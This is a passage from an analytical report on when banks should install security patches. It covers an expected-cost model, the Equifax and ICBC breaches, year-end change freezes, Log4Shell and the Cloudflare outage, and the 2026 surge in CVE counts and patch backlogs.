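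The 2% is the weak point, because two competent teams could easily choose 1% and 10%, and a tenfold difference changes the best wait by 11.5 days. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to test a patch for hours, days or weeks than for choosing the exact day.

When λ is uncertain, the bank should use its average value, not its most likely one. If there is a 90% chance that λ is 0.0002 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01, the average is 0.00118 and the best wait is 2.6 days. If λ were known to be 0.0002, the best wait would be 11.5 days, so the small chance of a very dangerous flaw is the reason to patch sooner.

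p is uncertain too. The 5% in the example matches the 2017 estimate of how many security fixes introduce a new error, but most such errors would never cost a bank $20 million. Other estimates are higher. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) cites one study that found 15% to 24% of sampled fixes in large operating systems were incorrect, and another that found a substantial rise in broken security fixes in 2026. If p and λ both double, the best wait stays the same and the expected cost doubles. Banks could therefore face both more outages and more breaches without any change in the best time to patch.

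### Losses that fall on others

A bank that counts only its own losses may patch on the wrong day. Customers whose data leaks can suffer fraud for years, and an attacker may use one bank to reach others. If these outside losses double the cost of a breach, the best wait is 3.5 days shorter than the bank would calculate from its own losses alone. Outages also hurt customers, as TSB's did, so F should include those losses too. If outside losses raise A and F in the same proportion, the best wait doesn't change.

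Vendors also affect the calculation. In *Security Patch Management*, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang modelled a vendor that chooses when to release patches and a firm that chooses when to apply them. The two schedules may not match, which makes the total cost to society higher than necessary. Sharing the cost of patching could align them, but making the vendor liable for damage would not be enough by itself.

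### If everyone waits

Much of the benefit of waiting comes from system administrators who compare notes online about which patches break things. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* studied how their knowledge develops after a release. Beattie and colleagues remarked in a footnote that their advice to delay would become much less effective if everyone followed it, but they didn't expect that to happen.

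Suppose every bank waits 11.5 days and does no testing of its own. Nobody has run the patch by then, so the chance of a bad change is still 5%. With λ at 0.0002, the expected cost is $1.23 million, compared with $1 million for installing at once. Each bank would gain by waiting a little longer than the others, but if they all did so, they would only lengthen their exposure.

Open-source developers are already debating how long to delay updates. Some use cooldowns, settings that make update tools ignore new releases for a few days, to avoid malicious releases that attackers publish after taking over a developer's account. In September 2025 such an attack hit about a dozen packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week, and the community caught it in roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. GitHub has since made three days the default wait for version updates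 in its Dependabot tool. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of early adopters that set a general delay chose seven days.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. This criticism is fairer for ordinary faults than for malicious code. Automated scanners can find malicious code before anyone installs it, and waiting gives them time to do so. They are much less likely to detect that a legitimate patch breaks a bank's overnight payments file.

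Security patches are the worst case for a general waiting rule. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* estimates that an 8-day wait raises a typical service's exposure to known flaws from 25 days a year to 200, and prevents one compromise every 69 years. The inputs are guesses, but they imply that waiting is worthwhile only if one compromise is worse than about 12,000 days of exposure. If a breach costs the same whether it comes through a malicious update or an old flaw, the size of the loss cancels out, and waiting is worthwhile only if λ, the daily chance of a breach through a known flaw, is below about 1 in 12,000. That threshold is the same for payment firms, although the post suggests they might pass the test because a compromise costs them so much.

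*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes replacing individual delays with a central queue that holds each new release for everyone while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. One participant in the Lobsters discussion of the post agreed with the idea but pointed out that the people who run the queue would have to decide which security fixes may skip it, and are reluctant to take on that work.

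Banks learn less than most users from other customers' experience with a patch, because few institutions run the same core product with the same software around it. A bank that installs the patch on a few of its own servers on the first day can find faults that no other customer would report.

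## Equifax and ICBC: where the delay came from

The formula for the best wait assumes that a bank chooses to delay a patch in order to test it. Equifax, the US credit bureau whose 2017 breach is often cited as a warning about slow patching, never made that choice. Its security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but the order didn't reach the people who ran the vulnerable system, and the flaw stayed open for more than four months. The 2023 attack on a US subsidiary of the Chinese bank ICBC looks more like a case of slow patching, although the evidence about how the attackers got in is weaker.

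### Equifax, day by day

Equifax collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. People who found a mistake in their records could upload documents through an online dispute portal, which Equifax had built with Apache Struts, a widely used open-source toolkit for web applications. In March 2017 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw in how Struts handled uploads. If the label describing a file's type was invalid, Struts copied the label into an error message and ran any commands hidden in it, so an attacker could take control of a server with a single web request.

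The main account of what followed is *Data Protection* (2018) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents and did not test the company's controls itself. Investigators for a House committee and a Senate subcommittee added details about the notice and the scans.

| Date in 2017 | Days since patch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 0 | Apache announced the flaw and released a fixed version. |
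| 8 March | 1 | The US government's computer emergency team sent out a warning, which Equifax received. |
| 9 March | 2 | Equifax's security team emailed the warning to more than 400 staff and told them to patch within 48 hours. |
| 10 March | 3 | Intruders found the portal, broke in and confirmed that they could run commands. They took no data. |
| 14 March | 7 | Equifax added a rule for spotting Struts attacks to its network monitoring. |
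| 15 March | 8 | Equifax scanned its internet-facing systems and found no vulnerable copy of Struts. |
| 13 May | 67 | Attackers began to steal data. |
| 29 July | 144 | An administrator replaced an expired certificate and noticed the attack. |
| 30 July | 145 | Equifax took the portal offline. |
| 7 September | 184 | Equifax told the public. |

Equifax's mailing list for the notice was out of date, so the notice never reached the people who should have installed the patch. The Senate subcommittee found that the developer who knew the portal used Struts was not on the list, and that the developer's manager was on it but didn't forward the message. Richard Smith, who had just left as chief executive, told Congress in October 2017 that one person had failed to pass on the instruction and a scanner had then missed the flaw. But a process that depends on one person forwarding an email is badly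 designed, especially when none of the 400 recipients has to confirm that the work is done.

The scan was supposed to catch such mistakes. It covered 958 internet addresses, but according to regulators' later complaint, Equifax had not set up its scanner to search everything that might be vulnerable. Equifax also had no complete inventory to compare the result with. If a list had shown that the portal used Struts, a scan that found no Struts would have looked wrong, and someone could have checked the server by hand.

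The monitoring rule of 14 March was a sensible compensating control, and Equifax had it in place within a week. It didn't work because the attackers used encrypted connections, which the monitoring device couldn't inspect without a valid digital certificate. GAO says the device's certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which presents the findings of a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, says Equifax left the certificate expired for 19 months. By either account, the device had stopped inspecting encrypted traffic well before Apache published the flaw. More than 300 of the company's certificates had expired, including 79 on equipment that monitored important systems.

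The portal needed only three databases. While searching them, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to another 48 databases unrelated to disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal work would require, but Equifax had set no limit. They then removed the data in small portions over encrypted connections, which looked like ordinary web traffic. This went on for about 76 days. After the administrator replaced the certificate, the device resumed its inspections, and signs of the intrusion were visible the same day.

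Equifax first estimated that the breach affected 143 million people in the United States. It raised this to 145.5 million in October 2017, after finding that a query it had thought unsuccessful had returned data. In March 2018 it identified 2.4 million people whose names and partial driver's licence details the attackers had taken, some of whom it had already counted. The FTC (2019), the US consumer protection agency, gives a total of about 147 million.

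In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and up to $700 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and 50 states and territories. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc* (2019) lists up to $425 million for consumers and a $100 million civil penalty to the bureau. In Britain, the FCA fined Equifax's UK company £11.2 million in 2023. The UK company had sent British consumers' data to its US parent for processing, and the FCA found that it had not supervised this arrangement as it would have an outside supplier.

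### Would faster approval have stopped it?

Faster approval would have made no difference to the portal, because nobody asked for a change to it. GAO reports that Equifax's investigation found four main factors behind the breach: identification, detection, segmentation (separating databases and networks from each other) and data governance (which includes controlling who can use passwords and sensitive records). None of the four concerns testing or approval.

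If the bank in the earlier 36-day example had run the same portal, it would have finished patching on 12 April, a month before the theft began. In the unlucky case of 51 days, it would have finished on 27 April, 16 days before the theft began. Even the average quarterly cycle, at 66 days, would have closed the flaw on 12 May, the day before. A bank with slow change control and a complete inventory would thus have done better than Equifax did with a 48-hour rule and no reliable inventory.

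This comparison holds only if the intruders of 10 March left nothing behind. GAO describes the theft in May as a separate incident from the first break-in. But an intruder who can run commands can also install a backdoor that a patch doesn't remove. Anyone who patches an exposed server after attacks have started should therefore also search it for signs of entry.

Meeting Equifax's 48-hour patching deadline wouldn't have kept out the first intruders. The security team sent the notice on 9 March, so the deadline fell on 11 March, a day after the break-in. To keep them out, Equifax would have had to install the patch or take the portal offline within three days of Apache's announcement. The first break-in is therefore an argument for acting faster, although the later theft had other causes.

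The other failures determined how much the attackers could take and for how long. If the portal could have reached only its own three databases, the attackers could still have broken in, but they would have had far less to steal. If the certificate had been valid in May, Equifax might have noticed the theft within days, judging by how quickly the administrator saw it in July. Limiting database access and keeping the certificate valid don't depend on how fast a company patches, and they would also have helped against a zero-day.

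The House committee's staff called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable" and blamed unclear lines of authority for a gap between the company's IT policies and what its employees did.

Before the breach, Equifax's head of security reported to the chief legal officer and its head of IT reported to the chief executive, so the people who found flaws and the people who fixed them had no common manager below the chief executive. Equifax has since made its security chief report to the chief executive, and it told GAO that it was introducing a process to confirm that staff have fixed each flaw. Many banks have a similar split between security and operations, which a faster approval procedure doesn't remove.

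### Where the lesson about speed still holds

Equifax was also slow at patching in general. According to the Senate subcommittee, a 2015 internal audit found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities that had been open for over 90 days, more than 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. The audit also noted the missing inventory. Equifax had the 48-hour rule, but it also had plenty of evidence that staff didn't meet such deadlines.

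The case also doesn't show that Equifax could have met the deadline if the notice had arrived. Struts is a component inside an application, so a team has to rebuild the application with the new version, test it and then replace the running copy. The portal belonged to a system that Equifax had first built in the 1970s, and a careful team might well have wanted weeks to do this. Equifax would then have had to choose between risking an outage and risking a breach, as any bank would.

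Equifax also had time that a company today can't count on. The theft began 64 days after the first break-in, so the company had two months to find the intruders or fix the flaw. An attacker who can use AI to adapt exploits and search unfamiliar databases quickly has less reason to wait that long. If the theft had started with the first break-in on 10 March, a 36-day process would have finished nearly five weeks too late, even with a perfect inventory.

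### ICBC and Citrix Bleed

ICBC Financial Services is a New York broker-dealer owned by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. It settles US Treasury trades for other firms. On 8 November 2023, ransomware disabled some of its systems. Citrix had released the patch for Citrix Bleed 29 days earlier, on 10 October.

Citrix Bleed affected NetScaler, a device that many companies use to let staff log in from outside. An attacker sent it a request with an extremely long host name, the part of a web request that names the site. The device cut its reply short to fit the available memory but still sent as much data as the full reply would have contained, so it also sent whatever was stored next to the reply in memory. That often included session tokens, the codes a device gives users after they log in. With a stolen token, an attacker could take over the user's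 session without a password or a code from a phone.

Mandiant found that attackers had been exploiting Citrix Bleed as a zero-day since late August, so a company could have lost session tokens before there was a patch to install. Mandiant also warned that sessions stayed valid after the update, so a company had to install the patch and then end every open session to keep out an attacker with a stolen token. A scan after the update would have found the new version and reported the flaw as fixed, even if the old sessions were still open.

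Other attackers soon followed. The US cable company Comcast said that intruders used the flaw to enter its systems between 16 and 19 October, six to nine days after the patch, and it later notified about 36 million customers. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 18 October and gave federal agencies until 8 November, the day of the ICBC attack, to fix it. The security firm Assetnote used patch diffing to build an exploit and published it around 25 October.

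### What the attack did to the Treasury market

ICBC Financial Services disconnected the affected systems, which cut it off from the firms it settled trades with. Bloomberg reported that staff sent settlement details to other parties on a USB stick carried by messenger. According to Reuters, the broker-dealer temporarily owed $9 billion, many times its own capital, to BNY Mellon, which settles Treasury trades. The broker-dealer's parent put in money to cover the debt.

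ICBC said it had cleared the Treasury trades made on 8 November and the repo trades (short-term loans against bonds) made the next day. Some traders partly blamed the attack for weak demand at a 30-year Treasury auction on 9 November, but its effect is hard to separate from other reasons investors had to stay away. The wider market kept working. ICBC also said the unit's systems were separate from those of the parent and its New York branch, which were unaffected.

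### How firm the link to Citrix Bleed is

ICBC has not publicly confirmed how the attackers got in. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that an ICBC NetScaler device was visible on the internet without the Citrix Bleed patch on the Monday before the attack. The attackers could have got in through it, but this doesn't prove they did. The Wall Street Journal reported that a US Treasury email connected the attack to Citrix Bleed and the criminal group LockBit. Later that month, CISA and the FBI warned that LockBit's partners were using the flaw, based partly on evidence from an attack on Boeing. This evidence makes Citrix Bleed the likely route, though no forensic report is public.

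The reason for the missing patch is even less certain. The patch may have been waiting for a test, a change board's approval or a maintenance window, or nobody may have known about the device, as at Equifax. The case is therefore good evidence that 29 days can be too long, but not that change control caused the delay.

Even so, faster patching would probably have helped here. In the 36-day example, most servers would still have been vulnerable on day 29 in about three cycles out of four. A two-week process would have finished before the ransomware attack on ICBC, though not before the intrusion at Comcast. A NetScaler device is also a good candidate for an emergency change because it faces the internet, the vendor supplies a complete update, and companies often run such devices in pairs, so an update needn't interrupt the service.

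### The cases compared

| Case | Days from patch to attack | Step that failed | Would speed alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, first break-in | 3 | The notice did not reach the portal's team, and its deadline was a day too late anyway | Only if Equifax had patched or disconnected the portal within three days |
| Equifax, data theft | 67 | Inventory, ownership and scanning left the flaw open; weak separation and monitoring made the theft larger | No, because nobody had started the work; even a 36-day process would have been fast enough with a complete inventory |
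| Comcast | 6 to 9 | Attackers used the flaw within days of the patch | Yes, if Comcast had patched within six days and ended all open sessions |
| ICBC Financial Services | 29 | Probably installation, for reasons that are not public | Probably, if it had also ended all open sessions and no attacker was already inside |

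## Change freezes at year-end

Even a bank with a complete inventory and a quick patching process usually stops making ordinary changes to its systems for a few weeks in December. This change freeze lengthens the exposure window for any patch waiting when it starts, and for many that vendors release during it.

### What freezes forbid

Some firms begin with a soft freeze, which slows changes, and follow it with a hard freeze, which stops all but critical ones. The *2026 Holiday Freeze Schedule* (2026), published in October by the US payment processor TabaPay, has hard freezes on 26 and 27 November for Thanksgiving and from 23 December to 3 January, each preceded by a soft freeze of two or three days. During the soft freezes, TabaPay takes on no new clients and may handle non-urgent requests more slowly.

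TMX, the group that runs the Toronto Stock Exchange and the Montréal Exchange, freezes its network for about three weeks. TMX's *Holiday Network Freeze* (2025) rules out new circuits, changes to network access and work on the cables under the data-centre floor. TMX queues requests received during the freeze and handles them in order afterwards. TMX Group's *Holiday Network Change Freeze* (2024) and the notices of the same name for 2023, 2022 and 2019 set almost the same rules for different dates.

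| Freeze began | Freeze ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2019 | 6 January 2020 | 24 days |
| 15 December 2022 | 9 January 2023 | 25 days |
| 14 December 2023 | 4 January 2024 | 21 days |
| 19 December 2024 | 7 January 2025 | 19 days |
| 18 December 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 19 days |

These notices concern connections and cabling, so they don't show that TMX leaves its software unpatched. The Wisconsin Department of Administration's *US Bank EPayment Notifications* lists two narrower freezes on a U.S. Bank payment application in the 2018 season, together lasting more than five weeks. They applied only to setting up one type of encrypted connection, and the bank could still move services into live use.

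Payment companies also freeze changes for the shopping season. Mastercard stops changing the payment software it develops for merchants to keep it stable on the busiest days (Benson, 2024, *Holiday code freeze best practices to help your development team*). Some banks add short freezes at quarter-end, when the finance department closes the accounts, and before a large migration, so that the system they move is the one they tested.

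Most freezes allow exceptions through the emergency route. The person requesting the change typically has to explain why it can't wait, how the team tested it and how they would undo it, and a senior manager decides. Fixes for faults that are already hurting customers, or for flaws that attackers are using, easily qualify. A patch for a flaw with no known attacks is harder to justify, although the best time to install it is before the first attack.

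### The case for a freeze

An outage in late December does more damage than one in February. Card payments peak then, and repairs may take longer because the engineer who understands the old core system may be on holiday. A failure in the programs that close the accounts, which run only once a year, could delay reports to investors and supervisors. All of this raises F, the loss from a bad change, in the formula for the best wait.

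Outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase in the same week of November 2026 have strengthened the argument. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, reported that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched security patches. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed security patching done in real time, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. That explanation suits the bank, since customers may forgive a security upgrade more readily than a mistake, but it fits the other accounts.

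Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) also urges caution, advising firms not to install patches on live systems until the patches have passed tests on less critical ones. Todd Schell, who wrote it, works for Ivanti, which sells patching tools and so has little reason to exaggerate the danger of patches. He normally expects a lull at the end of the year but sees no sign of one. Microsoft has reported about 1,000 CVEs or more in each of the past three months. Attackers were already using one of the 1,093 reported in November.

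A bank that freezes changes in mid-December still enters its busiest weeks with any faults it installed during the autumn. On 12 and 13 November an outage of Microsoft's online office software, Microsoft 365, affected about 80% of its customers. Schell reports that the bug came from an update in July and appeared only when the load exceeded the level Microsoft had tested.

Public data on incidents during and just after freezes are scarce, but the FCA's averages for 2019 allow a rough estimate of a freeze's effect. A firm that makes 670 changes a week would postpone about 2,000 in a three-week freeze. If 1.6% of changes cause an incident, the firm avoids about 32 incidents in those weeks, most of them probably minor. But it still has to make most of those changes later, so the freeze mainly delays the incidents until January, when they do less harm.

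### January's backlog and a public calendar

If the firm catches up over four weeks, it makes about 1,170 changes a week instead of 670, a rise of 75%. Staff are then under pressure to combine changes into large, riskier releases, and this happens at many firms at once.

Microsoft's December 2026 security patches are due on the 8th. In the earlier example with 400 servers, most servers get a patch 21 days after the cycle starts, so a bank that starts on the release day would reach them around 29 December. With TabaPay's freeze dates, those servers would have to wait for the first free weekend, starting on 9 January, 32 days after the release and three days before Microsoft's next batch is due.

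Attackers can plan around year-end freezes. TMX published its last four freeze notices four to eight weeks ahead, and anyone can guess the dates from earlier years. In August 2021 CISA and the FBI warned that ransomware groups had struck on holiday weekends, when offices are normally closed. A criminal who gets a working exploit on 20 December can expect many firms to leave the flaw open into January, with fewer people watching for intruders.

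A firm would gain little by keeping its freeze dates private, because customers and suppliers need to know them and most firms freeze in the same weeks.

### Log4Shell, December 2021

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record events. If the recorded text contained an internet address in a particular format, Log4j contacted that address and could run code it received from there. An attacker therefore only had to get such text into the records, for example by typing it into a login box. The flaw, called Log4Shell, existed in thousands of products, and many firms had no list of the ones that contained Log4j.

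| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | A security team at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. |
| 1 December | Attackers first tried to use the flaw, as Cloudflare later found in its traffic records. |
| 9 and 10 December | Exploit code became public, and Apache released a fix. |
| 13 December | Apache released a second version because the first fix was incomplete. |
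| 17 December | Apache released a third version, which removed a way to crash programs that used Log4j. |
| 28 December | Apache released a fourth version for a less serious flaw. |

Apache released four versions in less than three weeks. On TMX's usual dates, a freeze would have started between the release of the second version and a few days after the third. A firm that needed a separate exception for each version would have had to ask its senior managers for up to four exceptions, at the time of year when they were hardest to reach. Vendors also had to update their own products, so patches kept arriving for weeks.

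Supervisors pressed firms to act before the new year. On 17 December the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state, urged firms to assess their exposure immediately, including exposure through suppliers, and reduce the risk. It reminded them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. On the same day CISA ordered federal agencies to patch or otherwise protect affected systems that faced the internet by 23 December. The order didn't bind banks, but it showed that the US government considered a deadline two days before Christmas reasonable. On 4 January the FTC warned companies that it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps against the flaw, and cited Equifax's settlement. The FTC does not supervise banks, though its rules cover many other lenders.

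One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j emergency, according to a 2022 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated it. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. Its findings don't establish whether firms avoided attacks by working through the holidays or experts overestimated the danger.

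A bank that exempts security fixes from its freeze doesn't have to install every one immediately. For example, only an attacker who could already change Log4j's settings could exploit the flaw fixed in the fourth version, so a bank could sensibly wait until after the holidays to install it.

### React2Shell and Cloudflare, December 2025

React is a toolkit that many companies use to build web pages, and its Server Components feature runs part of a page's code on the company's server. On 3 December 2025, React's developers disclosed a flaw in this feature, which researchers called React2Shell, and released a fix. TechInformed reported that the developers gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 because an outsider could run commands on the server without logging in.

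Amazon's security team saw attacks within hours of the disclosure and linked some of them to Chinese state groups. Several attackers used public exploit code that didn't work, which suggests they were trying whatever they found as soon as they found it. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 5 December. Eight days after the disclosure, React's developers announced two more flaws in the same feature, and the fix for one of them was incomplete.

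A firm with a normal approval process could not have installed the patch in a few hours. Many firms relied on a web application firewall, which blocks incoming requests that look like attacks. Cloudflare runs such a firewall for a large share of the world's websites, and a change it made to improve protection against React2Shell led to an outage on 5 December (Cloudflare, 2025).

The filter holds part of each request in memory while checking it. Cloudflare was using a staged rollout to raise the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the default for a popular framework based on React, to protect more customers. Engineers then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off using a different system, which sends configuration changes to every server within seconds.

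The tool worked through a rule whose only job was to run another set of rules. Engineers disabled that rule with a kill switch, which quickly turns off rules that misbehave. They had never used the switch on a rule of this type. The program skipped the inner rules as intended, but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist, so it failed and sent visitors an error page. The bug had been in the code for years. CrowdStrike's crash in 2024 had a similar cause, a program that looked for a value nobody had supplied.

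The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. All of them were on the older version of its software. The newer version is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error.

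The outage came from a minor change that the engineers made while working on the urgent one, without the staged rollout they had used for the urgent change, which did no damage. A bank that shortens its procedures for an emergency can apply this lesson by using the shorter procedures only for changes that the fix needs, and by rolling out configuration changes in stages, as well as software.

On 18 November a different configuration change had caused a Cloudflare outage of about two hours and ten minutes. The company had planned to release such changes as gradually as software, but it hadn't finished the work when the second outage happened. It then locked down all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse mistakes. Two weeks later Cloudflare (2025) set out a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it put ahead of all its other work. This freeze was a response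 to a specific problem and had a condition for ending it, whereas a holiday freeze ends on a fixed date whether or not the systems have become any safer.

### What a 30-day freeze costs

In the expected-cost formula, each day a patch waits adds A·λ, the loss from a breach (A) multiplied by the daily chance of one (λ). A D-day freeze adds D·A·λ. If a breach costs $100 million, a 30-day freeze on one exposed system adds $0.6 million when λ is 0.0002 and $6 million when λ is 0.002.

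These figures assume the patch was ready to install on the day the freeze began. If the vendor instead releases it on that day and the bank would have tested it for 11.5 days anyway, the freeze adds only 18.5 days, or $370,000 at the lower rate.

The freeze also saves money, because an outage costs more at year-end than at other times. Suppose it costs k times as much. On the day when the bank would normally stop testing, the formula gives a remaining outage loss of A·λ·τ, where τ is 5 days in the example. Installing the patch on that day during the freeze therefore has an expected outage loss of k·A·λ·τ, while waiting for the freeze to end adds D·A·λ. Even if waiting removed all remaining risk of an outage, it would be cheaper only when:

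k > D / τ

For a 30-day freeze, an outage would have to cost more than six times as much as usual, and for a 12-day freeze like TabaPay's, 2.4 times. The danger of the flaw cancels out, because the same danger that makes waiting expensive also leads the bank to accept more outage risk in the first place. (If λ is so high that the bank would normally install the patch untested, the threshold is higher still.)

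The bank's third choice is to test for somewhat longer and install the patch during the freeze. The table uses λ = 0.0002 and the break-even case, where a year-end outage costs six times as much as usual.

| Choice | Days from release to installation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Install after the normal best wait | 11.5 | $0.83 million |
| Test nine more days, then install during the freeze | 20.5 | $0.51 million |
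| Wait until the 30-day freeze ends | 41.5 | $0.83 million |

Extra testing is the cheapest choice here because most of its benefit comes in the first days. With that option available, waiting the full 30 days is worthwhile only if a year-end outage costs about 150 times as much as usual, which is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that staff are available to run the tests.

The answer differs for fragile systems, where tests find faults slowly and τ is large. If τ is 15 days, the simple threshold for a 30-day freeze falls from six to two. With extra testing as an option, the threshold is about 2.7, and an old core system could well exceed that in the week when it closes the year's accounts. Delaying a new feature causes no breach loss, so the only loss from a freeze is the income or convenience the feature would have brought.

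### Narrower freezes

These results suggest freezing features and fragile systems while security work continues elsewhere. The table shows how much breach loss a 30-day freeze adds under four designs for the 400 servers, given one dangerous flaw whose patch is ready on the first day. The 40 servers that face the internet are treated as one system with λ at 0.002, and the other 360 as another with λ at 0.0002.

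| What the freeze covers | Exposed servers | Other servers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no exception granted | $6 million | $0.6 million | Leaves known flaws open |
| New features only | None | None | Other risky changes, such as network upgrades, continue at peak times |
| Everything except security fixes | None | None | A faulty patch can still cause a year-end outage |
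| The most fragile systems only | None | $0.6 million if all 360 count as fragile | Needs other protection for the frozen systems |

A feature freeze and a standing exemption for security fixes both let a bank patch a dangerous flaw, but the exemption lets fewer other changes through. It also spares the security team from arguing each case. The bank must define "security fix" clearly, however, because vendors often ship security fixes and ordinary changes in one update, and a project team that has missed its deadline has a reason to describe its release as a security fix.

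November's bank outages are the best argument against a broad exemption. If banks are installing patches faster than they can test them, exempting hundreds of patches defeats the purpose of the freeze. A bank could limit the exemption to serious flaws and exposed systems, and still require the usual testing and staged rollout. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information about cyber threats, recommends giving more weight to flaws that outsiders can reach, even if no attacks are known, and automating tests and approvals where possible. Both measures would make a limited exemption easier to manage with holiday staffing.

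HSBC has gone furthest in freezing other changes to concentrate on security. EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026) reported on 4 December that the bank was pausing non-mandatory system changes until the end of the year and moving all available technology resources to cyberdefence. HSBC's chief information officer, Stuart Riley, said no particular incident had prompted this. Security fixes presumably count as mandatory, since the pause is meant to strengthen the bank's defences.

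HSBC's pause also addresses the shortage of people, which a change in the rules alone does not, because engineers who aren't releasing features can test patches. Fewer other changes can interfere with the patches, too. The postponed projects will still compete for the same engineers in January. Any bank that exempts security fixes from its freeze also has to decide in advance who can approve, install and reverse one on 26 December, and make sure those people are on duty.

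## Too many patches, and choosing which cannot wait

Exempting security fixes from a change freeze helps only if the bank has enough people to install them. In 2026 the number of fixes became a problem separate from the speed of installing each one. A bank that can install any one patch within a week still falls behind if more patches arrive each month than its staff can handle.

### More flaws, but not as many more updates

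Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE entries from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In 2026 the monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Microsoft's monthly release covered about 100 flaws on average before June and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security research group, Talos.

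Part of the rise comes from record-keeping. The Zero Day Clock site notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers have been clearing old backlogs. But two thirds of the increase came from six issuers, including Microsoft, Oracle and Google's Chrome team. Entries that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for those from third parties. That pattern fits vendors searching their own code with AI better than it fits the arrival of new issuers. The AI explanation is hard to confirm because fewer than 3% of entries name an AI system as the finder.

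A bank installs updates, though, and one update can fix hundreds of flaws. Microsoft puts most of a month's Windows fixes into a single package, so a server that needed one Windows update in January still needed one in October. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* advises organisations to plan around the number of different products with flaws, because that affects their workload more than the number of flaws does. It expected a steady load for teams that patch live systems. That forecast may be too optimistic, since VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Bigger packages also contain more changed code to test, and the bank can't install only the fixes for dangerous flaws.

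### What organisations manage to fix

According to CyberScoop's coverage of Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

Verizon uses the KEV catalogue as its stand-in for critical flaws, according to the security firm runZero, rather than a severity score of 9 or more. The 26% therefore applies to a small group of flaws that attackers were already using, which makes it more worrying than the same figure for all severe flaws would be.

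The word "fully" also matters, because organisations partly fixed another 58% and left 16% alone (Blizine, 2026). A bank that has patched 399 of its 400 servers would presumably count as having partly fixed the flaw. One forgotten server can be enough for an attacker, as at Equifax, but the bank is much better off than one that has done nothing.

The security firm Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counts each affected machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that, by this measure, organisations had fixed 65% of cases within 28 days of the KEV listing in 2025, down from 73% in 2024. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at 9 days.

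Qualys blames volume. The number of cases rose 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, though some of that could come from Qualys scanning more machines. Verizon suggested that the results might show a "speed of light" for patching, because even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. But the data don't support a fixed limit on output, since organisations closed about 216 million cases within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%. They fell behind because the number of cases grew faster. Abbasi concludes that no extra staff or tooling can close such a gap and that firms need automated patching, which Qualys sells.

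Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so they end before the 2026 surge. They also cover organisations of every kind, so banks may do better or worse.

### A queue that only grows

Suppose a bank receives 400 fixes a month, each needing its own test and change request, but can install only 220, so the backlog grows by 180 a month. If staff install fixes in order of arrival, each new one waits behind the whole backlog.

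| After | Backlog | Wait for a newly arrived fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 180 | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 540 | 2.5 months |
| 6 months | 1,080 | 4.9 months |
| 12 months | 2,160 | 9.8 months |

Within six weeks, every new fix misses a 30-day deadline. A stricter deadline changes only the number of policy breaches the security team has to report.

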